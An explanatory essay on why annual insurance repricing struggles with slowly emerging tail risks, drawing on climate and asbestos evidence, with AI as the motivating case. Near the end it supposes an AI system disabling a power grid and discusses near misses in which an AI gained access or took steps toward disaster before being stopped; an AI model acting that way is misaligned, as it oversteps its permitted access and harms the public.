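# Why one-year insurance contracts struggle to price slowly emerging AI tail risks

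## How a one-year risk contract is priced and how a risk can emerge slowly

A household or company, the policyholder, pays an insurer a small, fixed premium. In return, the insurer promises to pay for specified losses, which are uncertain but could be much larger, up to a stated maximum called the limit. Life insurance and pensions can run for decades, but most cover for property, business interruption and legal liability lasts twelve months. The contract then lapses, and if both sides want to continue, the insurer sets a new premium and new terms, a process called annual repricing.

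Repricing insurance every year works well for risks that stay much the same or change slowly enough for last year's claims to guide next year's price. It is less clear that this works for a risk that builds up over many years and produces no claims until it produces a very large one. A tail risk is one where a loss is very unlikely in any one year but would be very large. Climate change, asbestos, pandemics and terrorism have all strained annual repricing, and advanced AI may be next. The technology is changing fast and insurers have little loss data on it. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, warns that losses from AI failures may exceed what the traditional market can bear.

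### Who carries the risk

Suppose a storm damages ten thousand houses that one company insures. The insurer pays its policyholders and then turns to a reinsurer, a company that sells insurance to insurers. Under the usual catastrophe contract, as Charpentier explains in *Insurability of Climate Risks* (2008), the reinsurer pays once the total from a single event passes an agreed threshold. Investors back both companies. Shareholders' capital pays claims when premiums run short, and other investors buy catastrophe bonds, which lose some or all of their value if a defined disaster happens. Together, they can cover only a limited amount of losses. In 2005, the twenty largest reinsurers collected $90 billion in net premiums, and catastrophe claims that year came to $86 billion.

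Insurers pass some of their losses on to reinsurers. EIOPA's *Report on non-life underwriting and pricing in light of climate change* (2021), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, describes the price cycle that results. After a severe event, reinsurers have less capital just as insurers want more protection, so reinsurance prices jump. After a run of years with low losses, capital is plentiful and prices fall. Insurers pass these changes on to their own customers at the next renewal.

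### What goes into the premium

Maynard and Ranger (2011), in *What role for 'long-term' insurance in adaptation?*, write the annual premium as

P = E(C) + E(X) + αK

E(C) is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. If a factory has a 1% chance of burning down this year and would cost $10 million to rebuild, E(C) is $100,000. E(X) is the expected cost of running the business, from selling the policy to settling the claim. The last term, αK, is the capital loading, where K is the capital the insurer holds against bad years and α is the yearly return shareholders demand on that capital. In their simulations, Maynard and Ranger set K so that the insurer stays solvent with 99.5% probability, which allows one failure in 200 years, and set α at 10% for a one-year contract.

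Rare, large losses affect the price mostly through the capital loading. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, so that expected claims are $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $19 million less than once in 200 years, so the insurer needs about $9 million of capital on top of expected claims. If a single cause with the same 1% chance triggers all 1,000 claims together, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has to prepare for a $1 billion loss and needs about $990 million of capital. At a 10% return, the capital loading rises from under $1 million to $99 million. Charpentier makes the general point that dependence between claims raises the capital requirement without changing the expected loss. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one cause triggers claims on many policies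 at once.

An insurer that leaves out the loading can look profitable for years and then fail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) simulates an insurance market for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The simulated insurer became insolvent when its premiums understated the tail, even though it had detailed records of each agent's actions. A loading based on the average of the worst outcomes raised the solvency rate from 1.7% to 23.8% where the charge for capital was low, and from 4.5% to 79.8% where it was high. The data are synthetic, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate actual rates.

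The price a customer pays can also differ from P. EIOPA lists the actuaries' figure as one of several inputs, and underwriters then adjust it for competitors' prices and for how readily customers leave. The law can also affect the price. In France, for example, the state sets a fixed percentage that customers pay for natural catastrophe cover, whatever the risk to their house.

### Which risks insurers will accept

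Most tests of insurability derive from nine criteria that Berliner published in 1982. Five are actuarial: losses should happen at random, they should be frequent enough to study, the insurer should be able to estimate the average loss and bear the largest possible one, and the policyholder should not know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market. Premiums must be adequate for the insurer without driving buyers away, and the coverage limit must be high enough to be useful. The last two require the cover to be consistent with public policy and with the law.

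Imbalances of knowledge matter because people who know they are high risks are keener to buy (adverse selection), and people who have bought may take less care (moral hazard). When the Geneva Association applied the nine criteria to generative AI, it rated the actuarial ones worst. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on that assessment and lists three criteria that generative AI fails outright: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and the imbalance of knowledge.

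Charpentier, who condenses the list to six conditions, gives two examples of how these conditions can fail. The first is that some losses have such a heavy tail that their average does not settle as data accumulate. One of his two statistical fits to American hurricane losses implied an infinite expected loss, so E(C) has no finite value unless the contract caps the payout. The second example concerns demand. A homeowner in Seattle complained of paying $768 a year for earthquake cover on a $250,000 house, with a deductible of $43,750, when the chance of a claim seemed to be "about zero". The premium implied a yearly probability of 0.37%, and the actual chance of an earthquake was about 0.4%, so the insurer could hardly have charged less.

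All these conditions describe a risk as it is now. EIOPA's randomness condition refers to a certain probability within a year, and no criterion covers whether that probability will be the same in ten years. *The insurability of the impacts of climate change* gives the usual short test, that risks be quantifiable, random and numerous, and contrasts this with the slow-onset problems that insurers have tended to regard as uninsurable.

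### Why the term is twelve months

American home insurance has always been sold in annual contracts that the insurer may decline to renew, as Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan note in *Long-Term Property Insurance* (2010). The one-year term is more a convention than a necessity. Commercial property contracts average twelve months across the EU but six to eight years in Slovenia, Austria, Italy and the Netherlands, according to European Commission figures cited by Maynard and Ranger.

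A customer who dislikes the price or the handling of a claim can soon leave a one-year contract. EIOPA connects the one-year term with a 1993 European directive on unfair contract terms for this reason, and Sweden limits the term to a year by statute. A buyer may also doubt that the insurer will still be solvent near the end of a long contract. *Long Term Insurance (LTI) for Addressing Catastrophe Risk* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2008) lists this doubt among the reasons why no market in long-term property cover exists.

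A one-year term limits an insurer's losses from a pricing mistake. British life insurers guaranteed pension rates during decades of high interest rates. Interest rates then fell, people lived longer, and the insurers needed tens of billions of pounds in reserves to honour the guarantees. A property insurer on annual terms can also raise its premiums after a disaster to rebuild its capital, which Maynard and Ranger call a "pressure valve" for the market. Without that option, it has to hold more capital from the start. In their simulation, a ten-year contract needed over 50% more capital than an annual one, even with a risk that was known and unchanging. An insurer that promised a customer one price for ten years would also still have to renew its own reinsurance, probably every year, at prices it could not foresee.

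### Three kinds of slowness

A risk can emerge slowly because its probability changes gradually, its claims develop slowly, or it spreads gradually across policies, and each of these distorts a different part of the premium.

The chance that the insured event happens in a given year, which insurers call the hazard rate, may itself be rising. A warming climate is the standard example of a cause, and AI systems whose capabilities grew faster than their safeguards would be another. In such cases, E(C) can be correct each year while rising from one year to the next.

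With long-tail liability, claims arrive years or decades after the harm. Asbestos is the classic case. Workers breathed in the fibres long before they fell ill and sued, and by the early 1990s the claims had brought the Lloyd's of London insurance market close to collapse. According to Aon's *Lloyd's Legacy Report* (2026), the market set up a separate company, Equitas, to deal with liabilities from before 1993. Annual repricing can't change the price of policies already sold. An insurer that learns in 1985 what its 1960 policy covered can raise the price of its 1985 policies, but not the premium it charged in 1960.

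Exposure can also build up unnoticed as more policyholders come to depend on the same supplier, building or piece of software, even though no single policy changes. The insurer's estimate of E(C) may then look reasonable while K is far too small. Often the insurer has not charged for the exposure at all, as can happen with silent cover, where a policy covers a risk only because nothing in it excludes the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) takes as its model the attacks of September 11, 2001, which in one day revealed a large exposure that insurers had neither named nor properly priced, and which discouraged business well beyond the sectors they hit.

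AI exposure already has some of these features. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes, and finds silent exposure in older policies for cyber incidents, professional errors, directors' liability, employment disputes and crime. CSIS also describes an accumulation risk, because many companies build on the same few AI models and the failure of one model could set off thousands of claims from policyholders with nothing else in common.

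### A hazard rate that grows 15% a year

Of these cases, a yearly market should handle the rising hazard rate best, so it is a fair test. Suppose a contract pays its full limit of $1 billion if a specified event happens during the year. The hazard rate is 0.1% in year 1 and grows by 15% a year, which doubles it about every five years. The insurer renews the contract annually with the same limit, and the calculations leave out interest, expenses and, for now, capital.

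| Year | Hazard rate | Expected loss that year | Expected loss, running total | Chance of at least one event so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.17% | $1.7 million | $6.7 million | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.35% | $3.5 million | $20.3 million | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.71% | $7.1 million | $47.6 million | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1.42% | $14.2 million | $102.4 million | 9.8% |

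In year 1 the correct expected loss is $1 million, and over twenty years the total is about $102 million. The first year's price therefore covers about 1% of the expected loss over the period, and more than half of that loss falls in the last five years. A company deciding in year 1 whether to do something that will add to the hazard for two decades is charged a premium based on a 1-in-1,000 chance of the event, although the chance that it happens at some point in those decades is nearly one in ten.

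The capital loading is harder to determine because it depends heavily on the rule for setting K. If the rule is 99.5% solvency within the year, this contract taken alone needs no capital until year 13, when the hazard rate first passes 0.5%. From then on it needs almost the whole $1 billion. If the insurer instead sets K to the average loss across the worst 0.5% of outcomes, K is $200 million in year 1, and a 10% return on that is $20 million, twenty times the expected loss. An insurer with many unrelated risks would need less capital, since those risks are unlikely to produce losses at the same time. Still, for risks like this one, the choice of capital rule can affect the price more than any refinement of the probability estimate.

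### Ten years without a loss

The table assumes a known hazard rate. In practice, the insurer has to estimate it, and past claims are a poor basis for estimating the rate of a rare event.

A standard method starts from a prior belief and updates it with each year's experience. Suppose the insurer's belief about the yearly rate follows a Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000, which is roughly equivalent to having already observed one event in 1,000 years. After n more years with k events, its estimate is (1 + k) / (1,000 + n). *Experience Rating in Subsets of Risks*, a paper in an actuarial journal, contains a proof of the general result. After ten years without a loss, the estimate is 1/1,010, or 0.099%, barely below the initial 0.1%. Meanwhile, the true rate for the coming year has reached 0.40%, about four times the estimate.

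The ten years without a loss would also give an underwriter little reason to suspect a growing hazard rate. The chance of seeing no loss in that time is 98.0% if the rate is growing and 99.0% if it is flat at 0.1%. An underwriter who began by giving the two possibilities even odds would end the decade at about 50.3 to 49.7 in favour of the flat rate. Even if the rate is growing, the chance of twenty years without a loss is about 90%. An insurer that kept updating in this way would collect about $20 million in premiums over those twenty years, against an expected loss of $102 million.

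A single loss in the first decade would not correct the estimate either, because it would raise it only to 2/1,010, or 0.2%, which is half the true rate. An insurer less sure of its prior would react more strongly to a loss, but also to years without one. With parameters of 0.1 and 100, which give the same starting estimate, ten years without a loss lower the estimate to 0.091%, so the less confident insurer cuts its price further than the more confident one while the risk grows.

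Pricing a risk with no recorded losses is a familiar problem for actuaries, and Fackler's *Rating without data* (2014) offers a practical method. He starts from the premise that "absence of losses is an item of information". He replaces the loss count with a slightly higher number, so that the estimated frequency never falls to zero, and requires that the premium not rise after a year without losses and at most double after the first loss. In his example, a reinsurer covers up to €100 million of natural catastrophe losses above €50 million. Ten years without a loss give an estimated frequency of 8.9% a year and, with an average payment of €61.3 million, a risk premium of about €5.5 million. A loss then raises the frequency estimate to 12.1% and the premium by 36%.

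This method is sensible for a treaty that expects a claim every decade or so. As Fackler states, it assumes that the past years are representative and that the risk has not changed structurally. A rising hazard rate breaks this assumption, and the rule against increases after a clean year then holds the price down while the risk grows. The method also cannot price very rare events accurately. Applied to ten clean years on the $1 billion contract, it would again give 8.9%, about twenty times the true rate. The price for events that rare has to come from a model, an engineering study or expert judgment instead of the claims record.

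Quiet years also lower αK, the other large term in the premium. Property catastrophe reinsurance prices fell every year from 2012 to 2017, according to EIOPA, as capital flowed in and competition grew. αK can thus fall for reasons that have little to do with the hazard, while the market's estimate of E(C) is also gradually falling.

### The case for annual repricing

Warren Buffett, who then ran the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, defended one-year pricing in his shareholder letter for 2015, as the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2016) reported. A shareholder proposal had asked Berkshire, one of the world's big insurers, to report on the dangers of climate change to its insurance business. Buffett replied that such worries might be warranted if the company sold ten- or twenty-year policies at fixed prices, but it sold one-year policies, so "increased possibilities of loss translate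 promptly into increased premiums". His example was GEICO, Berkshire's car insurer, whose average loss per policy rose from about $30 in 1951 to about $1,000 in 2015. GEICO did not need to foresee this in 1951 because it could raise premiums as costs rose. The increase would have ruined an insurer that had sold sixty-year policies at fixed prices, but it made GEICO much larger and more valuable.

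The arithmetic behind annual pricing is sound. In the $1 billion example, an insurer that knows only the current year's hazard rate charges $1 million in year 1, $1.15 million in year 2 and so on. By year 20 it has collected the $102 million that the risk was expected to cost, without ever forecasting more than a year ahead. Annual pricing also avoids charging early customers for a catastrophe that better engineering or new law may prevent. EIOPA reports the European actuaries' association's view that each individual insurer has a valid argument for pricing only the next year's risk and letting longer trends enter gradually.

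Insurers can also correct their estimates without waiting for claims. The firms that model storms and floods update their models regularly, and an underwriter can read safety research or incident reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that this gives insurers an advantage over regulators, because an insurer can begin with a crude price at any time, while regulators' rules tend to arrive too early or too late for a given technology. Cyber insurance provides some supporting evidence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews how insurers have priced new catastrophic risks, finds that they have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well so far, in a market that is still experimenting with its policy wording.

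Annual repricing protects an insurer only if it can estimate this year's hazard, which is much easier for some risks than for others. GEICO settles enough car accident claims every month to notice a rise in repair costs almost as it happens, so it can adjust its prices soon afterwards. The seller of the $1 billion contract sees one result a year, almost always no loss, so its repricing depends on whatever evidence is available before the first loss. It also depends on competitors recognizing the same evidence, because an insurer that correctly quadruples its price after ten years without a loss may lose the customer to one that has not.

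This defence reflects the insurer's position. Policyholders carry premium risk, the risk that next year's price jumps or that the insurer refuses to renew, and Project Syndicate's *Insuring Against Insurance* points out that an annual policy does not cover it. Supervisors add that repeated increases can price people out of cover. In the same letter, Buffett described a cyber, biological, nuclear or chemical attack causing mass devastation as a danger that he thought no American company or investor could shed. He wrote that the probability of such an attack is small over a short period but approaches certainty over a long enough one.

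## Climate risk and yearly repricing

Buffett was answering a question about climate change, and climate is the best place to check his answer. Global warming gradually raises the danger of some floods, storms and wildfires. Insurers have sold one-year cover against these hazards for decades, so researchers can compare changes in premiums with changes in the hazards.

### How a rising hazard gets into the premium

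A rising hazard can affect next year's premium through the claims record, catastrophe models, the cost of reinsurance and the supply of capital. The claims record is the slowest of these because an actuary who averages the last ten or twenty years of losses picks up a trend only as each new year replaces an old one. Catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of storms or floods and add up the damage to the buildings an insurer covers, can reflect a change sooner because modellers regularly recalibrate them with the latest events. Reinsurers cover the worst losses in many countries and have good models, so they have reason to notice a change early. Insurers then pass on what reinsurers charge. The supply of capital can also change premiums when the hazard stays the same.

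Better climate science does not always change insurance prices. In LSE's *Insurance, the law, risk and climate change*, Tiffanie Chan, Zaneta Sedilekova and Lucia Williams warn that although insurers now have long-term climate scenarios, their pricing can remain backward-looking and often still uses a twelve-month horizon.

EIOPA reported in 2021 that European insurers commonly leave climate change out of their pricing methods because they can reprice each year. On this view, premiums reflect the trend implicitly. Insurers add recent disasters to their data and adjust their terms at renewal, so they don't need a forecast for 2050. The European actuaries' association considers this approach valid for each individual insurer. An insurer that charged this year's customers for the storms of 2050 would lose them to a competitor.

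EIOPA accepted that insurers can reprice annually but concluded that the argument from annual repricing "may not be sustainable in the mid- to long-term". An insurer may forgo a premium increase that its contract allows in order to keep customers. If it does raise premiums year after year, or instead raises deductibles and widens exclusions, more households will go without cover. Insurance already paid for only about 35% of European losses from extreme weather and climate-related events. The actuaries and EIOPA can both be correct, because the actuaries' point is about whether one company's price is right for one year, while EIOPA's is about whether people will still be insured decades from now.

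### Prices that jump

In the cases that EIOPA collected, premiums did not rise a little each year with the climate trend. For example, before 2002, German insurers calculated flood premiums from an assumed maximum loss of €2.5 billion and an observation period of 100 years. The 2002 flood caused economic losses of about €11.6 billion. According to Schwarze and Wagner (2007), cited by EIOPA, insurers then raised the assumed maximum to €11–15 billion and extended the observation period to 200–300 years. Premiums in high-risk parts of Saxony rose by up to 60%, and insurers withdrew cover from very exposed areas.

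The insurers' estimate of the flood risk had been far too low, and they corrected it only after they had suffered the losses. The risk itself had not grown fivefold in one summer. One good result was that the share of Germans with flood cover rose after 2002, helped by prevention measures and better flood data.

In 2017, before the worst of the recent wildfire seasons, California's insurance department saw homeowners who had paid $800 to $1,000 a year receive renewal offers as high as $2,500 to $5,000. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly 350,000 rural homeowners in the state lost their wildfire cover, and replacing it cost much more. Many insurers on the US Gulf Coast also refused to renew policies after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Most of the homeowners they dropped found another insurer, typically with a higher premium and deductible.

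Premiums do not always jump after a disaster. EIOPA asked insurance associations in Portugal, Sweden and Germany to choose past disasters and report what followed. They chose the Portuguese forest fires of 2017, the Malmö flood of 2014 and the German flood of 2013, and in all three cases insurers neither repriced nor stopped offering cover. Because the associations picked the cases themselves, the three cannot show how common such restraint is. In Germany, the premiums that insurers had reset after 2002 may already have allowed for a flood like that of 2013.

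A price that stays steady after a disaster may still be wrong. All three associations expected climate change to increase this kind of damage. German insurers had worked with climate researchers on a 2011 study that projected flood losses would double or triple by the end of the century, and a 2016 update found that projection too low.

### What drove American premiums

These cases show that prices jump, but not how much of each jump comes from a change in the hazard and how much from a change in the cost of capital. Keys and Mulder tried to separate the two for American homes in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, a 2024 working paper revised in November 2025. Most American mortgage borrowers make a single monthly payment that covers principal, interest, property tax and home insurance. Keys and Mulder subtracted the first three, along with an estimate of mortgage insurance where borrowers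 had to pay it, and treated the remainder as the home insurance premium. This gave them over 74 million yearly premiums from 2014 to 2024.

The average homeowners premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, a 28% increase after inflation. Higher rebuilding costs explain about 35% of the nominal increase. Disaster risk also became more expensive to insure. In 2017, homeowners in a zip code one standard deviation riskier than another paid about $220 more a year, and by 2024 they paid $615 more. Keys and Mulder held their measure of each zip code's risk fixed at its 2023 level, so the larger gap reflects a higher price for the same measured risk.

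Their explanation starts from a simple formula for the premium on one house:

P = C × p × [1 + α(r + Cov/p)]

C is the cost of rebuilding, p is the chance that the house is destroyed this year, and r is the chance that the insurer's total losses exceed its own capital, so that its reinsurer has to pay. Cov is the covariance between those two events, and α is the reinsurer's markup over the claims it expects. The term r + Cov/p is the probability that the reinsurer has to pay if this house is destroyed. This probability is close to zero for a house that burns down in an isolated kitchen fire and can be close to one for a house on a hurricane coast.

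Suppose two houses each cost $300,000 to rebuild and have a 0.5% yearly chance of destruction, so the expected yearly loss on each is $1,500. The reinsurer is involved in 2% of cases where the first house is lost and 80% of cases where the second is. If the markup α rises from 1 to 2, the first premium goes from $1,530 to $1,560 and the second from $2,700 to $3,900. The second owner pays 44% more, although the danger to the house has not changed.

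US catastrophe reinsurance prices more than doubled between 2017 and 2024. To test how reinsurance prices affect premiums, Keys and Mulder took the quarter of zip codes with the most hurricane and wildfire risk and measured how closely losses in each zip code's county had moved with losses across its state from 2000 to 2013. They then compared premium changes in places with similar expected losses but different correlations. A 10% rise in reinsurance prices raised premiums by 2.6% where losses were perfectly correlated. The effect was 1.7% when they excluded Florida and controlled more strictly for each state's own risk pricing.

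In the tenth of zip codes most exposed to correlated disasters, the rise in reinsurance prices added $425 to the 2024 premium, about 45% of the increase in what homeowners there paid for disaster risk. Insurers also refused about 30% more renewals in the most exposed tenth of counties. The method assumes that, without the rise, premiums would have moved in parallel in places with more and less correlated losses. The premium gap between these places supports this assumption, since it narrowed slightly when reinsurance prices fell in the late 2010s and widened when they rose after 2020.

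One result suggests that premiums in a yearly market can reflect risk beyond the contract term. Keys and Mulder used 2053 projections of hurricane and wildfire risk from the First Street Foundation, a climate risk modeller. Among the most exposed zip codes, the rise in reinsurance prices added about $515 to premiums where the foundation expects risk to grow most and $205 where it expects the least growth. One-year contracts do not need to price risk in 2053, but Keys and Mulder suggest that big wildfire losses had persuaded reinsurers and investors that their models, which assumed a stable hazard, were already wrong. Home buyers in these zip codes paid about $43,900 less on average than they otherwise would have, apparently because they expected the higher premiums to last.

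The first version of the paper gave reinsurance a larger role in the price rise. Insurance Journal's *US Home Insurance Still Priced Too Low for Climate Risk* (2024) quoted its claim that a "climate epiphany" among reinsurers helped explain the increase, and its estimate that reinsurance accounted for nearly two-thirds of the extra cost of risk. Jacques de Vaucleroy, chairman of the reinsurer Swiss Re, objected at the time that inflation and expensive houses still mattered.

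### The renewals of 2025 and 2026

Reinsurance prices have fallen since January 2025. If reinsurers had raised them because they had learned that the hazard was higher, prices should have stayed high. Brokers track these prices with indices of the rate on line, which is the premium as a percentage of the cover bought.

| Renewal date | Howden Re | Guy Carpenter | Gallagher Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | −8% | −6.6% | |
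| January 2026 | −14.7% | −12% | −15% |
| April 2026 (US, year to date) | | −14% | |
| June 2026 | up to −25% | | |

The January figures come from Dyson (2025) and Dyson (2026), reporting for S&P Global. The April figure comes from the trade news site Artemis (2026), which called it the steepest fall in that index since 2014. The June figure comes from Artemis' *Accelerated softening, broader coverage terms help reinsurance buyers at June renewal* (2026) and is an average that includes larger cuts for insurers without recent losses.

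These cuts followed a year that began with the Los Angeles fires, the largest insured wildfire loss ever, according to Asia Insurance Post's report on the January 2026 renewals. Brokers attributed the January cuts to a surplus of capital. Guy Carpenter estimates in the same report show that reinsurers earned a 17% return on equity in 2025 and that their capital grew by another 9%. Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer and reinsurer Everest, told a conference that the price rises of a few years earlier were "a bit of an overcorrection" and that the high profits had drawn in competitors (Sclafane, 2026, *What Happens to Property Pricing in '27, Insurance, Reinsurance Execs Ask*).

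Some evidence suggests that prices did follow risk. Guy Carpenter estimated insured catastrophe losses at $121 billion in 2025, 18% below the five-year average after inflation. Reinsurers paid 11% of those losses, against 20% before the market changed in 2023. For Florida, Guy Carpenter (2026) said that June prices moved in line with a better loss outlook. But one mild year is weak evidence about a rare hazard, and a fall in the reinsurers' share changes only who pays for a storm.

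Howden Re's *1 June 2026 property-catastrophe renewals* (2026) describes a widening gap between reinsurance prices and the surrounding risks, including inflation and interest rates. The broker estimates that another cut as large as June's would push much of the industry's returns below the cost of capital by 2027. The market nonetheless expects further cuts. Bender (2026), writing for the rating agency S&P in *Viewpoint*, forecasts pressure on prices through 2027. *Property reinsurance prices most likely to fall 7.5% to 15% in 2027* (Evans, 2026) reports on a Moody's survey whose respondents expect cuts in that range.

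Renewal prices in these two years therefore mostly followed the supply of capital. Part of the earlier increase may still be a lasting response to the hazard, because the cuts were far too small to reverse a doubling.

### Price regulation as a rival explanation

Some of the gap between price and risk may come from regulation rather than the one-year term. American states regulate home insurance, and in some of them insurers struggle to get higher premiums approved. Oh and colleagues (2022), whose research Keys and Mulder draw on, found that insurers facing strict regulators shift part of their costs to customers in other states. Keys and Mulder found little sign that higher reinsurance costs had reached premiums in the strictest states. Refused renewals rose about as much in those states as elsewhere, so strict price rules did not keep cover available either.

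Regulation is a good explanation for why premiums lag behind risk in those states. It does not explain the German case, where insurers' own assumptions about the maximum loss were too low, or the swings in reinsurance prices, which companies negotiate among themselves.

Evidence from Florida also points to capital as a driver of premiums. Kalda, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Storm*, studied over 4 million properties covered between 2002 and 2023 by Citizens, the state-backed insurer for people who cannot find private cover. Premiums jumped in the same year in counties that a hurricane hit, and a year later, by about half as much, in counties it missed.

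Premiums in the counties the storm had missed rose only when Citizens' capital was shrinking, which fits an effort to rebuild that capital better than a higher estimate of hurricane risk for the whole state. When its capital was growing, Citizens rejected more claims in those counties instead. Citizens is a public insurer, and a private one might behave differently.

### The horizon problem

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called the wider problem the "tragedy of the horizon" in a speech at Lloyd's of London. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015), he argued that the worst effects of climate change will come after the period that most decision-makers plan for. The horizon for monetary policy is about two years, and for financial stability policy about a decade. Early action is cheaper because the risk depends on accumulated emissions, but the people who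 could act early will not bear the consequences of waiting.

Carney told insurers that their models, capital rules and short-term policies left them well placed to manage physical risks in the near term. He warned that their future was still not secure, and that customers would suffer as insurers adjusted prices and withdrew cover. In extreme cases in the Caribbean, storms had made private cover unobtainable. Mortgage lending then dried up, house values collapsed and people abandoned neighbourhoods.

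Like the company in the $1 billion example, someone who builds a house on a flood plain pays only for this year's risk. The flood risk in 2050 affects the decision to build only through what later buyers will pay for the house.

Waiting to price climate risk may be expensive. Tesselaar and colleagues (2020), whose projections EIOPA reports, modelled how European households decide whether to buy flood insurance as premiums change under different climate scenarios. In their projections, average premiums rise about 3.5 times by 2080 under moderate emissions and about 4.5 times under very high emissions. The share of households in high-risk areas that cannot afford flood insurance rises from 23% in 2020 to 36% in the moderate scenario and 41% in the high one. Where insurance is voluntary, so many people drop it that most of the population at risk of flooding ends up without cover. These projections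 assume that reinsurance stays cheap, so a shortage of capital would make the outcomes worse.

Other projections are much milder. In 2009, the Association of British Insurers estimated that 4°C of global warming would raise the inland flood part of premiums by about 21% across Great Britain. The two studies cover different countries and measure different things, but the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain a price for 2080 would be and helps explain why an underwriter would rather not quote one.

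A premium that grows 3.5-fold between 2020 and 2080 rises by about 2.1% a year on average. Reinsurance prices fell by six or seven times that percentage at the January 2026 renewal alone. A trend this slow is hard to see in any one year's price, and a 15% price cut can hide many years of it.

### When the hazard outruns the price

Whether annual repricing works also depends on how fast the hazard grows. Insurance Day's *Viewpoint* describes this problem as rate-induced tipping, in which a system that could have adapted to a slow change fails because the same change happens quickly. It argues that insurance markets are particularly vulnerable because they are among the first to deal with the effects of climate change.

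Yearly repricing works less well the faster losses grow. Suppose an insurer sets next year's expected loss equal to the average of the last ten years' losses, and suppose, generously, that losses arrive exactly as expected each year. If losses grow by 2% a year, about the pace in the Tesselaar projections, the insurer collects 90% of what it needs, and its profit margin might cover the rest. If they grow by 15% a year, as in the earlier $1 billion example, it collects 50%, and it goes on charging half the right price for as long as that growth lasts, even though it reprices every year.

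Averaging over fewer years would shorten the delay, but one bad or good year would then move the price much more. Insurers can also shorten it by using a model that estimates the current hazard directly, as they have done for storms, but they need enough losses to build and check the model.

### Losses to learn from

Climate hazards cause such losses constantly. Möhr, Yong and Zweimueller (2025) report in *Mind the climate-related protection gap*, written for the Bank for International Settlements' research institute on financial supervision, that insured losses from natural catastrophes have exceeded $100 billion every year since 2020. They caution that climate change may not yet be the main reason for the increase, because rebuilding has become more expensive and more people live in exposed places. These causes are difficult to separate, but insurers have a great deal of data to work with.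 After a moderate hurricane, an engineer can relate wind speed to damage on thousands of roofs and use the result to estimate the damage from a stronger one. Carney said Hurricanes Andrew, Katrina and Ike had improved the industry's models, and most insurers survived all three.

An AI catastrophe has no comparable series of smaller versions. Insurers can collect claims for everyday AI errors, such as a chatbot that misquotes a price, but these have different causes from an AI system that disables a power grid. Even with thousands of such claims, insurers could not tell how likely the larger event is. The closest substitute would be near misses, in which an AI system gained the access or took the steps that a disaster would require but someone stopped it in time. Underwriters could learn from near misses only if developers recorded them and shared the records.

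## Liability claims that arrive decades after the harm

Insurers of asbestos companies eventually had hundreds of thousands of claims to learn from, but most arrived decades after the insurers had sold the policies that covered them, too late to change what they had charged.

### From the dust to the old policy

A shipyard worker who breathed in asbestos dust in 1966 might not have been diagnosed until 1996, because the diseases asbestos causes, including the cancer mesothelioma, commonly take twenty to fifty years to appear. If he then sued the companies whose insulation he had handled, each would have had to find out who had insured it thirty years earlier. The paperwork might be missing, and the insurer might have merged or failed.

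The insurers then disputed which year's policies had to pay. The disease had developed slowly, so the harm could belong to the years of exposure, the years without symptoms that followed or the year of diagnosis. In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the asbestos company Keene could claim under any policy it had held from a victim's first exposure until the disease appeared. For the shipyard worker, that could mean thirty annual policies. Underwriters setting premiums in 1966 could not have accounted for this ruling.

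Hiller, who studied the litigation against the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, calls such harms "insidious injuries". The long delay is only one difficulty. Some exposed people never fall ill, those who do may live far apart, and their illnesses can have other causes. Powerful companies could use this confusion to postpone liability and sometimes escape it.

Many of the old policies were in London, where large American manufacturers had bought much of their cover. According to *Two Insurance Markets Separated by a Common Language?*, a guide by the law firm Duane Morris, American lawyers who handle long-tail claims still regularly encounter London policies from before 1993. Equitas, which took over the old liabilities of Lloyd's, was still finding such policies years after its creation. It set aside an extra £399 million when a review of potential defendants turned up policies it had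 not recognized as targets for claims, according to The Independent's *Equitas sets aside extra £399m to deal with asbestos claims*.

### What asbestos cost

About 730,000 people in the United States filed asbestos claims between the early 1970s and the end of 2002, costing businesses and insurers more than $70 billion, according to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*. Claimants sued more than 8,400 companies, and the lawsuits had driven 66 of them into bankruptcy protection by then, RAND economist Stephen Carroll said in the Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Injury Payouts Reach $70 Billion*. He thought the bankruptcy count might be too low because nobody kept a master list.

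The rating agency AM Best estimates what American property and liability insurers will eventually pay for asbestos claims, after reinsurance. It raised its estimate from $75 billion to $85 billion in 2012 (Claims Journal, 2012) and to $100 billion in 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2016). The estimate rose by a third in about four years, even though insurers had already been paying asbestos claims for decades. AM Best attributed the rise to new legal strategies and better medical treatment, which changes how long patients live and what their care costs.

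The estimate has stayed at $100 billion since. AM Best's *Best's Special Report*, which covers the accounts for 2024, calculates that insurers have already paid or set aside for claims all but $3 billion of it. Yet the asbestos losses that insurers recorded rose 37.3% that year to $1.5 billion, the highest in five years. Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) cites S&P's figure for the increase, nearly 29%. Insurers were still recording new losses half a century after American asbestos use peaked in 1973.

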